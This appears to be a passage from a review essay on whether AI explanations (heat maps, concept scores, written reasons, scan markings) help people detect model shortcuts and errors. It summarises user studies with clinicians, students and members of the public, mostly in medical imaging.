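None of the aids helped the uninformed group detect the shortcuts. Only the concept scores helped the informed group, and only when the cues were visible. Somebody has to choose the concepts in advance, so these scores are of little use for finding a cue that nobody suspects.

Adebayo and colleagues' measurements suggest why heat maps failed. A map can mark a hospital tag only if the image contains one. On untagged images, the researchers compared maps from models that relied on the tag with maps from models that didn't, and found no conclusive sign of the shortcut. On tagged images, the maps also raised false alarms about models that didn't rely on the tag. An auditor may therefore miss the shortcut by inspecting only untagged images, or wrongly suspect a sound model after inspecting tagged ones.

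*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and it offers a way to score explanation methods. A high score would be encouraging, but it would not show that a person looking at the explanations would notice a shortcut.

Clinicians can miss a shortcut even when the heat map marks it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with a model's ratings for three possible causes. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-rays.

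*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, reports how AI models affected clinicians' accuracy. The clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Reasonably accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. Models with a deliberate bias, such as giving a high rating for pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps didn't help clinicians recover from this drop, even when the maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

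To benefit from such a map, a clinician would have to notice that the bright area lay over bone, infer that the model was responding to age, and then discount its rating. The experiment doesn't show which of these steps people failed at. A written label such as "it rates older patients as having pneumonia" would have let them skip the first two steps, but someone would have had to discover the bias before writing it.

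### Written reasons for wrong answers

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that was right on ten of them and wrong on two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy compared with judging without AI.

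| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with showing only the AI's prediction, written explanations brought the largest gain when the AI was right (4.8 points) and the largest loss when it was wrong (6.5 points). The AI was right 83% of the time, so written explanations improved the overall result even though they made people worse at catching errors. They would be worse than no explanation if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time, assuming these effects stayed the same.

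A vision transformer classified the moles, and a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote plausible explanations for the transformer's answers. When the transformer misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the two halves of the mole had different shapes. Xu and colleagues report that the explanations rarely mentioned signs that were absent from the photograph, but often cited criteria that the mole met only partly or unclearly. Even when an explanation described the mole accurately, it gave participants no information about which features the transformer had used.

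Low-quality text was also persuasive. When the AI was right, written explanations had a more noticeable advantage over heat maps and similar images among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist such errors. They asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease themselves, which is a harder task. Wrong AI predictions hardly changed these doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them. But the doctors named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not fall much. Comparing them with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence. A larger share of the students than of the doctors were never right when the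 AI was wrong, which suggests that expertise helps.

The order affected the doctors' reliance on the AI too. The share who were never right when the AI was wrong was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's prediction and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. Asking for the doctor's diagnosis first may therefore reduce this kind of reliance, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

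Cohen and colleagues' second experiment compared written explanations with stated probabilities. They chose ten hard RAVEN puzzles, six that the AI got right and four that it got wrong, and assigned 100 students to five groups of 20. Students caught an error if they rejected the AI's answer and also found the right one. Students given written explanations caught 16.2% of errors, while those shown the AI's probability for each possible answer caught 37.5%. Each group had 80 chances to catch an error (20 students with four wrong answers each), so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 errors caught.

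The difference in catching errors is large, but the evidence for it is limited because the differences across the four groups with AI support weren't statistically significant (p = 0.055). The group with written explanations also accepted more of the right answers than the group with probabilities, 84.2% compared with 75.8%. Overall accuracy was 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

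The two groups' advice also came from different models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplying the answers and written explanations and a network called DCNet supplying the probabilities. Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting than DCNet's. DCNet also often spread its probabilities over several answers, so students could see that it was uncertain and which answer was next most likely. A confidence figure does not always protect people from wrong advice, since Xu and colleagues' participants saw one with the bare prediction and still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong.

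According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and stated that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. The August 2026 revision drops that claim and concludes that the best form of support depends on the task.

### Explanations that readers can check

Cohen and colleagues' third experiment produced the opposite ranking. It used text-only logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Students with explanations from ChatGPT-5 caught 47.5% of its errors, compared with 35.0% for students who saw probabilities and 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. The students with explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, while the AI got 60% right.

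Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation fits a verbal problem better than a visual one. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument with the argument on the page, but has to translate a sentence about a visual pattern back into shapes. Their comparison can't establish this, because the model and the quality of the explanations changed along with the task. SmarterArticles describes five related studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people worked with a maze and a simulated AI. Whether people relied too much on the AI depended partly on how difficult the task and the explanation were, which supports the idea that people check an explanation when doing so is worth the effort.

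This could also explain why markings on brain scans have helped clinicians. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees examined 50 head scans for bleeding. In separate sessions, each person reviewed every scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both a prediction and markings on the scan. The markings made people less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their diagnoses, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding. Ignoring correct advice did more harm overall than following wrong advice.

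*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI was right in 80% of the cases. With correct, marked advice, the odds of a right diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI, which would take a reader who is right 75% of the time to about 85%. This odds ratio combines the benefits of the correct prediction and the markings, and excludes cases where the AI was wrong.

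A mark on a scan shows the clinician where to look for blood, and a radiologist can check that place. The mark can be useful even if the AI reached its answer another way. The study is therefore good evidence that visual annotations can help people diagnose, but it gives little evidence about whether clinicians understood the model.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues also found benefits from written explanations. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Radiologists who received GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received GPT-4's standard output, which gave little or no explanation.

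The researchers conclude that the step-by-step reasons helped radiologists identify errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, and not in comparison with the standard output. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice in 80.0% of cases with the list, 30.4% with step-by-step reasons, and 30.6% with the standard output.

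Part of the improvement came from GPT-4 being more accurate when it worked step by step, at 80% of cases compared with 75% for the standard output. A regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct still favoured the step-by-step format. The advantage was no longer significant when the analysis included only cases in which all formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this also removed cases in which the advice could have mattered most.

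Other results from medical imaging are mixed. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports better diagnoses with explanations that resemble a dermatologist's. The earlier *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations from a similar system increased dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with an AI that gave none. In the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, only eight studies (15.7%) have a low risk of bias. In one of these eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not significant.

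### How a label can mislead its reader

A label names a cue, and the reader supplies the meaning. A doctor who reads "irregular border" will probably think of the outline of a mole, but a network that responds to any ragged, high-contrast edge, including a hair across the skin, could be given the same label. Xu and colleagues suggest that the phrase may even change how people see the photograph, so that an ambiguous outline begins to look irregular. They didn't test this, but one could test it by asking people to rate the border before and after they read the explanation. There is better evidence that people misjudge their own names for cues, since they were most confident about DINOv2's internal features but comparatively bad at locating and describing them. It is a conjecture that such mistakes lead people to misjudge a whole system.

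Readers may also assume that a label based on some images applies to all images. This assumption would have worked well for the huskies and wolves, because one rule explained most of the classifier's answers. For the ImageNet photographs, people who had studied heat maps were no better at predicting new answers than people who had not. Adebayo and colleagues' comparisons show how the assumption could fail in an audit, since a label based on untagged X-rays could describe those X-rays well but leave out the hospital tag. None of these experiments measured how many images readers thought a label covered, so how often people overextend labels is unknown.

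A third mistake is to take a reasonable-sounding label as proof that the model uses no shortcut. The closest evidence is that members of the public followed wrong diagnoses more often when a written explanation came with them. But this evidence concerns single answers, and a model can give a wrong answer without using a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues' uninformed participants missed the shortcuts with or without explanations. The explanations didn't help them notice the problem, but there is no clear sign that they made participants more confident in the model. A direct test would use a classifier that relies on a planted tag. Half the participants would read a sensible label that leaves out the tag, half would read no label, and the researchers would compare how many in each group recommended the classifier.

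Choosing explanations for their medical plausibility could make this mistake more likely. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) describes a comparison of four heat-map methods on images of lymph-node tissue. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the areas that pathologists had marked, while SHAP was the most faithful to the networks. A hospital that picked the maps its pathologists found most sensible would therefore have missed the most faithful ones. No pathologists made diagnoses with the maps in that study, so it did not test how the maps affect judgement.

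An explanation that seems wrong can also put people off a useful model. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some clinicians lost trust because the model's comparisons between ultrasound images didn't match their own way of estimating age. The clinicians' willingness to use such algorithms fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 over the study, but without a comparison group, it's unclear whether the explanations caused the fall. The model's average error was 9.4 days alone, compared with 14.3 for clinicians who had both its estimate and its explanations, so the clinicians would have done better on average by accepting its estimates.
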